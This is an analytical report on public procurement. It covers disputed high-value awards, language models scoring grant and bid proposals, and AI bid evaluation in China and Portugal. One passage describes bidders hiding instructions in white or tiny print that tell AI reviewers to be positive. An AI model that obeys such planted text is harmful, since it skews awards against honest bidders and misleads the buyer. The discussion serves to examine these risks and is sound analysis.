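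However, honesty and skill are hard to separate. The measure Baltrunaite and colleagues used to identify weak municipalities combines corruption risk with education and openness, so a mayor whose town scores badly cannot tell whether to train the staff, investigate them or publish more records. These remedies cost different amounts, and training a corrupt official may only help him hide the corruption.

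Checks on buyers vary widely. The Punjab auditors controlled purchases in advance, and some auditors made them more expensive. Rival bidders are another check, because an official who has to invite ten firms will find it harder to overpay a friend. Inspection after completion is the check most compatible with discretion, because inspectors judge the result and leave the official free to choose. But it requires records of how the works were carried out, and Baltrunaite and colleagues found that this information was missing for many Italian towns' tenders and became scarcer when discretion increased.

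A government could therefore give its buyers more freedom where staff are competent, several firms still compete and someone inspects the finished work. Where these conditions are missing, binding rules are safer, at least until the government can create them.

### The discretion that software would replace

In the Italian works auctions from 2000 to 2005, officials could choose whom to invite, but they did not judge the quality of the bids, which competed only on price. Software that scores written proposals would replace a different judgement, and an official may be good at one and poor at the other. For example, she may know which builders are reliable without being able to say whether a staffing plan deserves 22 points or 31.

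The Italian scoring auctions come closer to that task. They selected suspect winners slightly more often, but had smaller overruns. A program might remove the opportunity to sell marks, or it might lose whatever knowledge led officials to better builders. None of these studies replaced officials with an algorithm, so they cannot show which effect would be larger. The evidence from thresholds also comes mostly from contracts worth a few hundred thousand euros or dollars. It may not apply to a defence ministry buying fighter aircraft, which faces few bidders and has little chance to learn from repeat purchases.

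It is also difficult to use these results to decide how to pursue policy goals, because most of the outcomes measured are prices, delays, cost overruns and facts about the winning firm. Suppose an official uses her discretion to choose a builder who costs 2% more but cuts emissions by a third. A study of prices would record only the extra 2%, so her choice would look worse than a cheaper one that ignored emissions, even if the council had made emissions its main goal.

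A government could test these questions directly by adapting the Punjab design. It could randomly assign offices to use a published formula, a software ranking that officials may reject, or their usual procedures. Researchers would then need to compare emissions and jobs after the work was done, as well as prices.

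## Four high-value awards in which the evaluation method was disputed

A country replaces its fleet of tanker aircraft perhaps twice in a century, so researchers cannot compare hundreds of such awards as they can with small building contracts. They have to rely on the records of a few large competitions that ended in an inquiry or a legal challenge. These records show in unusual detail how an evaluation went wrong, but not how often that happens, because nobody holds an inquiry into an award that every bidder accepts.

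### The TFX fighter

In 1961 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Air Force and the Navy to develop a single aircraft, the TFX. The Air Force wanted a plane that could fly low and fast over long distances to drop bombs, while the Navy wanted one that could circle above its carriers and shoot down attackers. McNamara expected a shared design to save about a billion dollars.

Boeing and General Dynamics competed through four rounds of evaluation. In November 1962 the military selection board recommended Boeing, and senior officers of both services agreed, but McNamara chose General Dynamics.

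The officers gave most credit for performance. McNamara thought both designs were good enough and cared more about commonality, the share of parts the two versions would have in common. General Dynamics promised more than four fifths and Boeing about three fifths. He also doubted Boeing's cost estimates, because its design used more titanium and several features untried on such an aircraft. Before the last round, he had told both firms that he wanted a common design and believable cost estimates, but he had not said how much performance he would give up to get them.

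The doubt about costs could easily have decided the award. Suppose Boeing bids 100 and General Dynamics bids 105. If Boeing's costs are likely to overrun by 15% and General Dynamics's by 8%, the expected costs are 115 and 113.4, so General Dynamics is cheaper. If Boeing's overrun is only 12%, its expected cost falls to 112 and Boeing is cheaper. The comparison therefore depends on estimates of the overruns, and a Senate subcommittee chaired by John McClellan wanted to see them.

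The written case for choosing General Dynamics was five pages long. The head of the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, testified that his staff had found no independent cost estimate behind the decision. McNamara said that he had relied on his own judgement, formed during his years at the Ford Motor Company. The lack of analysis also made it harder to dismiss suspicions of political favouritism. General Dynamics planned to build the aircraft in Texas, the home state of Vice President Lyndon Johnson, and the Navy secretary had run a bank in Fort Worth that lent to the company. The subcommittee issued its final report in 1970, eight years after the award.

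By then the Navy had cancelled its version, which was too heavy for carriers. The Air Force's version, the F-111, cost more than twice the original estimate but served until 1996. This does not prove that the officers were right to prefer Boeing, because nobody built Boeing's aircraft, which would also have had to satisfy both services. McNamara was right that the firms had underestimated their costs, but that does not show he was right about the difference between them. The decision to share one aircraft probably did more harm than the choice of builder, and comparing the two bids could not have revealed this.

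### The first tanker award

Forty-five years later, the Air Force tried to quantify a similar judgement about Boeing's costs. It wanted to buy up to 179 tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight, for about $35 billion, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF officials comment on GAO tanker bid decision*. Boeing offered a tanker based on its 767 airliner. Northrop Grumman won the contract in February 2008 with a larger tanker based on the Airbus A330.

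Boeing protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, which also rules on complaints from losing bidders. GAO's *The Boeing Company* (2008) describes how close the competition was.

| | Boeing | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the main aircraft requirements | Blue (the same for both), low risk | Blue, low risk |
| Estimated life-cycle cost | $108.044 billion | $108.010 billion |
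| Cost risk during development | Moderate | Low |
| Fleet effectiveness | 1.79 | 1.90 |

The fleet effectiveness values came from a simulation of wartime demand. A value of 1.79 means that 100 Boeing tankers could do the work of 179 existing KC-135Rs. The Air Force would need about 106 of Boeing's aircraft to match 100 of Northrop Grumman's. The estimated costs differed by $34 million, or 0.03%. Nobody can forecast decades of fuel and repair costs that accurately, so the two bids were effectively tied on cost.

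The Air Force used the tradeoff method, so no formula decided the award, but it had promised to respect an order of importance, with nine "key performance parameters" first, then other important attributes, then everything else. In aerial refuelling, most of Boeing's major advantages were in the first group and most of Northrop Grumman's were in the last. The Air Force could have decided that large advantages on minor points outweighed small ones on major points, but GAO found no sign that anyone had made that comparison.

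GAO upheld the protest on seven grounds. One was that the Air Force had told bidders they would get no credit for exceeding its objective for the amount of fuel a tanker could deliver at a given distance, then counted Northrop Grumman's larger margin above that objective as a key reason for choosing it. Another was that officials had treated the bidders unequally. They told Boeing that it had fully met a particular objective, later decided that it had only partly met it, and did not tell Boeing, while they went on discussing the same objective with Northrop Grumman. They also excused Northrop Grumman's refusal to commit to a maintenance deadline as an "administrative oversight".

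The cost errors are the most instructive, because they involve the question that McNamara had answered in his head. The Air Force thought Boeing had not justified its estimate of one-off engineering costs, so it raised the estimate using a *Monte Carlo* simulation, which draws thousands of random outcomes from a range of possible ones. But the range described how the costs of entire weapons programmes tend to grow, and GAO saw no indication that this predicted the growth of Boeing's engineering costs. Officials had also based the cost of new hangars and runways on a hypothetical plan instead of the actual proposals. Once GAO had allowed for the errors, Boeing was the cheaper bidder.

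GAO rejected many of Boeing's other complaints and did not decide which aircraft was better. Its announcement, GAO (2008), described errors that could have changed the result of a close competition. The ruling shows that the Air Force used a poor method to argue that Boeing's development would be expensive, but it doesn't show that the development would have been cheap.

Several of the errors concerned how officials valued size. They found the fuel and cargo capacity of Northrop Grumman's larger aircraft very attractive, although the aircraft also took up more space at airfields. If they valued size more than was stated in the tender documents, they could have revised the documents and let both firms bid again. Boeing made bigger airliners than the 767 and might have offered one.

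### 372 requirements and a price

The Pentagon cancelled the competition in September 2008 and started again. The new rules, published in 2010, left far less to officials' judgement. A tanker had to meet 372 mandatory requirements. The Air Force then adjusted each bidder's price for fuel use, construction at airfields and performance in the wartime simulation, so an aircraft that burned more fuel had a higher adjusted price. The lowest adjusted price would win. Officials would consider 93 optional features only if the two adjusted prices were within 1% of each other.

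That last rule creates an odd cutoff. If the adjusted prices were around $30 billion, 1% would be $300 million. A bidder whose price was $290 million higher could win because of its optional features, while one whose price was $310 million higher would get no credit for them. Crediting a fixed sum for each feature, for example, would have avoided the cutoff, but the Air Force would have had to defend 93 separate prices, each of which the loser could dispute.

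Northrop Grumman dropped out, complaining that the rules favoured a smaller aircraft. Its European partner EADS, the parent of Airbus, bid without it. Boeing won in February 2011 by about 10%, a margin large enough that the optional features did not count. EADS did not protest, so the formula worked as a way of making an award that would survive a challenge.

Boeing had promised 18 of the tankers, now called the KC-46, by August 2017 but delivered the first in January 2019. The crew member who steers the refuelling boom watches the other aircraft on a screen. In some light, the cameras made distances so hard to judge that booms scraped the aircraft they were refuelling. By 2025 the Air Force did not expect a full replacement for the camera system until 2027. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the programme.

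Boeing, rather than the taxpayer, bore those losses because the development contract capped government payments at about $4.9 billion and the aircraft prices were fixed. The government's forecast of its own total cost fell while Boeing's losses grew.

It is harder to say whether the formula caused the trouble. It gave bidders a strong reason to cut their prices and no credit for a design that would be easier to develop. In 2008 the Air Force had judged Boeing's development to carry more cost risk than its rival's, but the new method did not take such judgments into account. If officials could have considered that risk, they might have paid more for a design that needed less development.

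Another Boeing contract suggests that the contract type matters more than the scoring formula. In 2018 the company agreed to convert two 747s into presidential aircraft for a fixed price of $3.9 billion. It had no rival, so no scoring formula influenced the price, yet it has lost more than $2 billion on the contract and is years late. Both programmes set a fixed price before the design was finished, which was risky. But Boeing ran both, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the contract type from the effect of the company. The rival tanker might also have had problems, since an Australian A330 tanker lost its boom over the Atlantic a month before Boeing won the tanker contract.

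The KC-46's boom is so stiff that the A-10, a slow attack aircraft with modest engines, struggles to push against it. The Air Force is paying for the redesign because Boeing had met the standard that the Air Force accepted. At least this one defect was unrelated to the price formula or the contract type. Evaluators could use the 372 requirements to test only what had been specified correctly.

### The West Coast rail franchise

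In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport was looking for a company to run the trains between London and Glasgow for more than 13 years. Bidders competed mainly on how much they would pay the government. A bidder could win by promising more than its trains were likely to earn, take its profits in the early years, and default when it could no longer afford the payments.

Earlier competitions had dealt with this by discounting each promise for risk before ranking it, according to the Laidlaw Inquiry (2012), led by Sam Laidlaw, a businessman on the department's board. This time the department ranked the promises without that discount. Suppose one bidder promises £5.5 billion, of which officials doubt £600 million, and another promises £5.2 billion, of which they doubt £100 million. The second bidder would win under the old method, with £5.1 billion against £4.9 billion, but the first would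 win under the new one, as long as its parent company could provide enough security.

That security was a *subordinated loan facility*, money that the parent company agreed to lend the train operator if the operator got into difficulty. The department had not worked out how to calculate the loan when it invited bids in January 2012, and had no time to build a tool to do so. It decided to use a model that officials had built to design the franchise contract's scheme for compensating the operator if the economy grew much less than forecast.

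Under the published guidance, officials would first reduce any of a bidder's forecasts that they found optimistic. The model would then run the reduced forecasts through 500 possible paths for the economy and count how many bankrupted the operator. The department would accept a default rate of 4.4%, or 22 paths in 500. If the count was higher, officials would increase the loan until the count fell to 22.

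The model gave the size of the loan in 2010 prices, but officials read the result as cash. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) gives the example of FirstGroup, one of the bidders, whose £252 million loan should have been about £355 million after inflation.

The second fault concerned how strongly rail travel follows the economy. The model raised economic output to the power of 1.4 to predict demand, while officials used a power of 1.8 when they adjusted the bids. If output is 10% below forecast, revenue falls 14% short under the first figure and 17% short under the second. The difference is large over a long franchise. With the higher figure, the loans the department requested would have left a default rate of roughly 30%, or 150 of 500 paths.

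Bidders could not find these faults because the department did not share the model. Officials knew that bidders might challenge its assumptions, and that withholding it might also lead to a challenge. They issued a simplified "ready reckoner" instead. Under the reckoner, a bidder with a 5% profit margin could absorb up to £160 million of reductions to its forecasts if they were spread evenly over the franchise. It needed a loan of 60p for each pound beyond that, so reductions of £300 million would require a loan of £84 million. But bidders did not know what reductions the department would make, and the reckoner and the model gave different results. In June 2012 the loan for Virgin, which already ran the line, was about £90 million under the model and about £72 million under the reckoner.

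A few days later the department's technical advisers revised their reductions. Virgin's loan fell to zero, and FirstGroup's rose. Fourteen officials met on 27 June to settle the figures and chose £40 million for Virgin and an extra £140 million for FirstGroup. The Laidlaw Inquiry heard conflicting accounts of their reasons. Some recalled a worry that a larger loan might make FirstGroup withdraw. The two bids also carried similar risks for the first ten years, so it seemed odd to ask so much of one company and nothing of the other. Nobody mentioned the published guidance, which required the figures to be set using the model. Papers later sent to ministers said the loans met the 4.4% target.

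The officials had some reason to be uneasy. A zero loan looks wrong for a company taking on billions of pounds of obligations, and the model was in fact producing loans that were far too low. But instead of asking why, they replaced its figures with their own, which kept the underlying error and also treated the bidders inconsistently. Being able to overrule software gives officials little protection against a bad result if they cannot find out how the software produced it.

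The department announced in August that FirstGroup had won, and Virgin went to court. While preparing its defence, the department discovered the errors, and it cancelled the competition on 3 October. The National Audit Office put the cost by December at £8.9 million, nearly half of it for reviews. The final cost was much higher because the department also refunded the bidders, and UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* puts it at £50 million or more. The department also paused three other competitions, and by November 2015 it had awarded ten contracts directly to existing operators, according to the National Audit Office's *Reform of the rail franchising programme* (2015).

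Laidlaw took no view on whether Virgin should have won, and he saw no evidence of bias against the company. The case is weak evidence on whether formulas work better than judgement, because the department's formula was faulty and the department ignored the published rules when it used judgement. In its *Response to the report of Laidlaw review*, the department concluded that a "purely formulaic assessment" was unlikely to suit such large and complex deals, and promised to tell bidders where it would use commercial judgement.

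Bidders were still tempted to promise too much, even when the department took more care with the loan. In 2015 a partnership between Stagecoach and Virgin took over the East Coast line after promising the government £3.3 billion over eight years. By then the department was questioning bidders' forecasts more closely and requiring support from their parent companies. The partnership had still overestimated its revenue, and the government ended the franchise in 2018.

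### The Magnox clean-up

The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a British public body, ran a competition for a contract to clean up 12 old nuclear sites. The contract was worth just over £4 billion for the first seven of its 14 years, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. In 2014 the authority chose the Cavendish Fluor Partnership over a consortium called Reactor Site Solutions by 1.06 points out of 100. EnergySolutions, a member of the losing consortium, sued.

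The judge went through the disputed marks one by one, which took up 573 of the judgment's 948 paragraphs, according to Bevan Brittan's *Lessons to be learned from the case of Energysolutions*. He corrected marks that were clearly wrong rather than simply substituting his own opinion of each answer. Mondaq's *Successful procurement challenge against the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* explains that he tested the marks against the reasons the authority had given the losing bidder at the time, so the authority could not rely on better reasons it thought of later. vLex's *EnergySolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* gives the result.

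| | Authority's score | Court's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cavendish Fluor Partnership | 86.48 | 85.56 |
| Reactor Site Solutions | 85.42 | 91.48 |

Most of the change came from marks that the authority had wrongly withheld from the loser. However, EnergySolutions chose which marks to dispute, and it had no reason to point out where its own consortium had received too many points or its rival too few. The court's scores are therefore not a neutral re-marking of both bids. They are very good evidence on whether the original result could stand, but less good evidence that the true gap was six points.

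The more serious finding was that the winner had failed two pass-or-fail requirements and should have been disqualified under the authority's own rules. The judge found that the evaluators had avoided disqualifying it by giving it passing marks. They had an understandable motive, since they would otherwise have had to reject a leading bidder over two answers among hundreds, after a long and costly competition. Strict thresholds are meant to remove discretion, but evaluators still have to judge whether a bid meets them, and they are more tempted to pass it when the penalty for failure is harsher.

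In March 2017 the authority settled with the losing companies for nearly £100 million. Later that year the National Audit Office put the total cost of the failed award, including legal fees and staff time, at about £122 million.

At the time of the settlement, the government also announced that it would end the contract after five years instead of 14. This was largely because the work described in the tender did not match the work that the sites needed and the expected cost had risen by about £2 billion, rather than because of the scores. In its final report in 2021, a public inquiry led by Steve Holliday, a former head of National Grid, criticised the complexity of the competition and the authority's poor knowledge of the condition of its sites.

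If the authority had marked the bids correctly, Reactor Site Solutions would have won and the authority would have avoided the lawsuit. But the contract would still have described the work wrongly, which was the larger problem. Reactor Site Solutions might have coped better with this, since EnergySolutions already ran most of the sites.

### Errors in the scores and questions outside them

Mistakes were much easier to find when the evaluation used numbers. The British transport department cancelled its award seven weeks after announcing it, and GAO ruled on the tanker award in under four months. The Magnox case took more than two years, but ended with an answer precise to a decimal place. McClellan's subcommittee spent far longer on the TFX and could never establish whether McNamara's view of the costs was reasonable, because he had left no calculations to check. His judgement might have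 been better than the Air Force's simulation, but outsiders could show errors only in the simulation.

In the tanker, rail and Magnox cases, the errors came to light because a large company could afford to challenge the result. A small firm that lost a catering contract by one point might never learn that the council had added up the marks incorrectly. Close scores also encourage challenges, since one corrected mark can change the winner. A buyer can respond by improving its analysis or, as in the second tanker competition, by making the award harder to challenge. But a rule that is easy to defend in court may give no credit for things the buyer cares about.

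The questions that caused the most trouble were often ones the scores did not cover, such as whether two services should share one aircraft, what work the nuclear sites needed, and how hard a slow aircraft should have to push against the boom. A scoring method compares bids with each other, so it cannot detect a mistake that affects every bid equally, and adding more criteria would not help. Someone with the power to delay the competition needs to examine the specification before bidding begins. The rail department held such a review in November 2011, but too late to deal with all the problems it found before inviting bids in January.

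Numbers alone are not to blame for these omissions. McNamara used his own judgement freely, and he did not reconsider the shared aircraft either. Officials who have spent two years preparing a competition are reluctant to ask whether they are buying the right thing, whatever method they use to choose the winner. Scoring may make this worse, because people who must mark hundreds of answers by a deadline have little time for anything else. Software that did the marking would free some of that time, but it could also let the authority ask for more answers.

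## How well software evaluates bids and how far people check it

Software could take over some of the marking of bids if it marks about as well as officials do, or if officials reliably catch its mistakes. Researchers have recently begun to test both conditions, though mostly on research proposals and other funding applications, because few authorities let outsiders see the bids they receive.

### How much evaluators disagree

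Human evaluators are not a demanding standard for software to meet. Authorities seldom ask two panels to mark the same bids, so the best evidence comes from research funding, where several experts score each application. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The rank correlation between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At that level, two reviewers comparing the same two applications will prefer the same one roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

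Members of the final panels agreed more, at 0.38, although they marked only the stronger applications. But they had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments first, so some of their agreement may come from reading the same opinions. Officials may find bids easier to mark than grant applications, because it is easier to judge whether a caterer has enough cooks than whether a theory is original. But a criterion such as "quality of the proposed approach" probably leaves as much room for disagreement as a grant application does.

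Dekel and Schurr (2014), in *Cognitive Biases in Government Procurement*, found in experiments that procurement officials who could see the prices favoured the cheaper bid when they marked quality. The authority then counts price twice. In the earlier example of fixed-scale scoring, one quality point was worth 4 units of money, so 3 unearned points would give the cheaper bid an extra advantage of 12 units. Officials can avoid this by marking quality before anyone opens the prices, and by withholding the prices from software that marks quality.

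### What language models have marked

Thelwall and colleagues asked six language models to score the British applications. Confidentiality rules limited them to small and medium-sized models that could run on the funder's own secure system. They gave the best one, Google's Gemma 3 27B, ten differently worded requests per application and averaged its answers. Its agreement with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly lower than the agreement between reviewers, and its agreement with individual panellists was 0.14.

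Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested large language models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Two expert panels had scored 26 of the same applications and agreed at 0.62, though with so few applications the true agreement could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81. The best combination of models reached 56% of the panels' agreement, a figure that is uncertain for the same reason. Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores "pattern-based guesses" because the models did almost as well from the title and summary as from the whole text.

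The figures are much higher at a neutron research facility in Tennessee, where scientists compete for instrument time. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) had a model compare every pair of proposals in a funding round, then built a ranking from the wins and losses. The model's rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.2 to 0.8, typically about 0.6. Ding and colleagues broke ties using the human scores, which raises the correlation somewhat.

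| | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| British reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| British panellists | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Swedish panels | 0.62 | About 0.35 at best |
| US neutron facility | – | 0.2 to 0.8 |

Comparing every pair of proposals would be too much work for a human panel. At the costs Ding and colleagues estimate, a model could make all 780 comparisons among 40 proposals for under $4, while three human reviews of each proposal would cost about $6,600.

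The method suits contract awards less well. It measures how consistently one bid beats the others, not how much better it is. A bid that is slightly but clearly better wins every comparison, but the buyer needs to know the size of the difference to decide whether extra quality is worth a higher price. Losing bids can also change the winner, as they can with relative price scoring. Even if bid A beats bid B when the two are compared, B can still finish first by beating several weaker bids that A loses to.

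All the models in these studies are smaller or older than the best now available, so newer ones may agree with experts more closely. But many public buyers will face the same limits as the British funder, because bids contain trade secrets that they cannot send to just any outside company.

### Why agreement does not show that the best bid won

Suppose a panel's mark for a bid depends equally on the bid's quality, how well it is written, and chance, while a program's mark depends equally on the writing and chance alone. If quality, writing and chance vary independently and by the same amount, the program's marks have a correlation of 1/√6, or about 0.41, with the panel's. The marks of two such panels would have a correlation of 0.67. The program therefore reaches about 60% of the correlation between human panels without measuring quality, which is what the buyer cares about.

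These figures are close to the Swedish ones, so a correlation with a panel can't rule out that the Swedish scores reflected only style, though the similarity doesn't prove that they did. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, since a model that scored bids perfectly would agree with this panel at only 0.58.

A better test would compare rankings with results. Ding and colleagues checked whether higher-ranked proposals later produced more publications, using a measure on which a random order would average 0.5. On one instrument the human ranking scored 0.47 and the model's 0.48, and on another they scored 0.51 and 0.54. Neither did clearly better than chance, although Ding and colleagues are right to conclude that the model does no worse than people. The test had to leave out rejected proposals, which produce no experiments to write about, and the accepted ones may be too similar for any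 ranking to separate. Tests on contract awards would have the same limit, because only the winning bidder carries out the contract.

### Checking documents in Portugal and Latvia

Software has a better record when an official can look up the right answer. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checked about 80,000 claims from Portuguese households for money spent on solar panels, new windows and other energy-saving work. Each claim came with about eleven documents. The system compared the invoices and certificates with the applicant's form and marked any mismatch for an official to check.

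Officials handled about 20% more claims with the system than without it. In a test on 200 claims, 88% of its outputs were accurate. It checked about 35 items per claim, so officials could expect around four errors per claim, most of them minor, such as a misspelling or a false alarm. It rarely missed a real mismatch. Applicants appealed less often, in 20.4% of cases instead of 25.8%. The drop in appeals is weaker evidence because officials joined and gained experience during the same period, and there was no comparison group.

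The University of Latvia built a tool for Latvia's Central Finance and Contracting Agency, which oversees purchases made with EU money. The tool reads a buyer's tender rules and draft contract and answers several dozen questions, such as whether a requirement restricts competition without good reason. Two specialists often need several days for this review. In a test on one procurement procedure, the tool could handle about 70% of the questions at the first stage, according to the agency's director in ECM Connection's *Latvian Scientists Create A Tool For More Efficient Public Procurement Evaluation* (2026).

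The tool does not assess bids, and the 70% is the share of questions handled, whether or not the answers were correct. The OECD's *AI in the evaluation of EU projects* (2025) lists accuracy in Latvian among the things the project set out to measure. Outsiders could help measure it, because the researchers released their code and test material, including the University of Latvia's *Procurement Validation Dataset*. This kind of tool could be more useful than one that scores bids, since requirements written for a single firm harm competition before any bids arrive.

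### China's national programme

China has gone furthest in using AI to evaluate bids. On 10 February 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and seven other agencies listed 20 uses of AI in public tendering, from drafting documents to supervision. Selected provinces and cities should introduce the most important ones by the end of 2026, and the rest of the country by the end of 2027. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (Zhu, 2026) quotes a commission spokesperson describing the aim as "AI-led review with human assistance". The main motive is to fight corruption. Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that the systems should also supervise evaluation committees' decisions.

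Most local systems began with the items that need the least judgement. In Shijiazhuang, software checks 18 of them, such as whether a business licence is valid. Experts can click on any result to see the page it came from, and they can change the result, which the system records. In July 2026, five experts used the software to check 29 bids for an electrical contract. They finished in under an hour and a half instead of at least three hours, according to the transaction centre's director in 河北新闻网's *AI+“双盲”，企业点赞“很阳光”* (2026).

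Other places leave people less to do. Changzhou's construction bureau lets buyers choose whether to use the city's system, but those who do "should accept" its results on objective items (常州市住房和城乡建设局, *关于在我市房屋建筑和市政基础设施工程招标投标领域推行应用智能辅助评标的通知*). Hainan has used AI for an entire evaluation of multifunction printer suppliers (中国政府采购报, *海南首例政府采购全流程AI评审落地*, 2026). Printers are a sensible place to start because a buyer can specify them almost completely.

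Technical proposals for dams and river works take much more judgement to assess. For these, Zhejiang province built a system in which a general-purpose language model uses over 2,000 assessment rules written by more than 30 water engineers. The system comments on each proposal, and the experts give the marks. *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Zhejiang Daily*, describes a pilot in which the experts' marks differed from the system's assessment by 5.1% on average, at least 75% less than before they had its help.

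The province presents this as a more uniform standard, but the result would look the same if the experts had started to follow the system. They have a reason to do so, because officials review the evaluation afterwards and enter large deviations in the supervision and credit records. An expert who thinks the system has misread an unusual dam design can say so, but this may harm her own record.

### Accuracy claims that nobody has checked

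Operators and vendors report high accuracy, but none of the following figures has been independently confirmed. Guangzhou's trading group claims over 93% accuracy in marking objective items, according to 陈 (2026), in *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”*. Zhejiang's figure for checking whether bids meet the formal requirements is 99.9%. In *ChatGPT instead of an expert*, the software company Forgent claims that the kind of software it sells finds relevant passages in tender documents with "near 100% accuracy", compared with 50–70% for general chatbots.

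An accuracy rate can be correct and still mislead. One tender in Zhejiang attracted 288 bidders, and the system made 122 checks on each bid, or about 35,000 in all. If one check in a thousand were wrong, the system would make about 35 mistakes in that tender. Some would not matter, but one could disqualify the best bidder. A buyer would therefore need to know how many errors wrongly exclude a bid, and who decided what the right answers were.

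The Chinese city of Hefei reports that its system produced an evaluation report on a purchase of lifts in 15 minutes, a task that would usually take five experts three and a half hours, and that the panel approved the report unanimously. Experts later reviewed 657 cases and unanimously adopted the system's findings 91.17% of the time, according to People's Daily Online's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province*. An adoption rate reveals little about whether reviewers catch errors. If 100 of 1,000 findings were wrong, a reviewer who overturned 90 of the wrong ones and a reviewer who overturned 90 correct ones would both have an adoption rate of 91%.

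| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings adopted | 91% | 91% |
| Wrong findings corrected | 90 | 9 |
| Right findings overturned | 0 | 81 |
| Errors left | 10 | 172 |

Hefei's evidence on collusion is more convincing, because an investigator can verify it by comparing the bids. In a sewer project, the system found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in two bids that were supposed to be independent.

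### How automated marking goes wrong

Language models sometimes invent things. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, which it had prepared with the help of a language model and which cited works that do not exist. In a bid evaluation, a model might credit a caterer with a food safety certificate that is not in its bid. Hefei's developers try to prevent such errors by tying the model's output to specific regulations. The model should then invent fewer rules, but it can cite a real rule and still misread the bid. The page links in Shijiazhuang are more useful for catching this kind of error, since an expert who clicks on one will see that the certificate is missing.

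Models also give most applications similar marks, which is a less visible fault. In one of the British funding calls, the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 on a six-point scale, compared with 0.29 for Gemma's. Averaging ten answers accounts for some of the difference, but the effect on a contract could be large. Suppose quality counts for 60 points, so that each point on the scale is worth 10. Two bids one standard deviation above and below the average would differ by about 16 points with human marks and by 6 with the model's. If the weaker bid scores 10 points more on price, it loses under the human marks but wins under the model's, although the published weights are the same.

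The authority could multiply the gaps between the model's scores to restore the usual spread. It would have to estimate the factor from human marks, and multiplying would enlarge the model's errors along with the real differences between bids.

吉 reports a warning from Zeng Zhen, chief engineer at a Zhejiang design institute, that the system could also underrate an innovative design that lies outside its historical data. The Portuguese researchers found a different weakness in a second system, which helped officials assess companies' plans to expand abroad. When it sorted planned activities into types, it matched the officials' labels about 70% of the time and the applicants' own labels more often. This tendency to accept what applicants write makes it a poor defence against exaggeration.

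Bidders will adapt as well. If firms have their own models write answers that cover every published criterion, bids will read alike, as Beriro expects, and marks will depend mainly on small differences in wording. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tend to rate their own text more highly, so a firm might gain by using the same model as the authority. Bidders could also hide instructions to the software in their bids. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, in white or tiny print that a human reader would miss. An authority can strip hidden text from a bid. To guard against polished but empty answers, it would do better to ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as an interview with the proposed site manager.

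### Whether people correct the software

Governments usually respond to these risks by requiring a person to review the software's output. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and then blame the person assigned to oversee it. He would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the software, and to submit that evidence to public review.

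Much of the worry concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists who were reading mammograms suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly, and even the most experienced only 45%.

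Results are more mixed in studies of public decisions. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In one experiment with members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, a pattern the paper calls *selective adherence*. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had just made them more careful.

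The Dutch results show that people treat a machine's advice much like an expert's. This should not reassure procurement officials much, because people may defer too much to experts too. Selective adherence would also be hard to detect in procurement. An official who distrusts small firms might accept every low mark the software gives those firms and question only the high ones, and each decision would look like careful review.

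In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to bid evaluation. They had 228 people screen 48 entries in a health innovation competition, some with recommendations from a language model. On subjective criteria, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with written reasons. Tillipman wants software to give reasons so that officials can check its marks, but reasons also make a mistaken mark more persuasive.

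Human review helps most where people are better at the task than the software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. If this holds for procurement, officials who override a reliable automated check of certificates will often introduce errors, but they may still improve on the software's assessment of a staffing plan.

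An authority can test how carefully its staff check the software's findings by planting errors. It could add 20 false findings to a batch from a finished competition, such as a claim that a certificate is missing when it is on page 12, and count how many the reviewers catch. This would take a few days' work, and the authority would learn much more from it than from an adoption rate.

### Marks first, cross-check or draft

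An authority can also have officials record their own marks before they see the machine's, so that the software can't influence their first judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one in which they had to decide first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation, though people liked them less. A large computer science conference gave its reviewers AI comments only after they had written their reviews, and 27% of those who accepted the comments then changed their text, according to Sandström and Thelwall.

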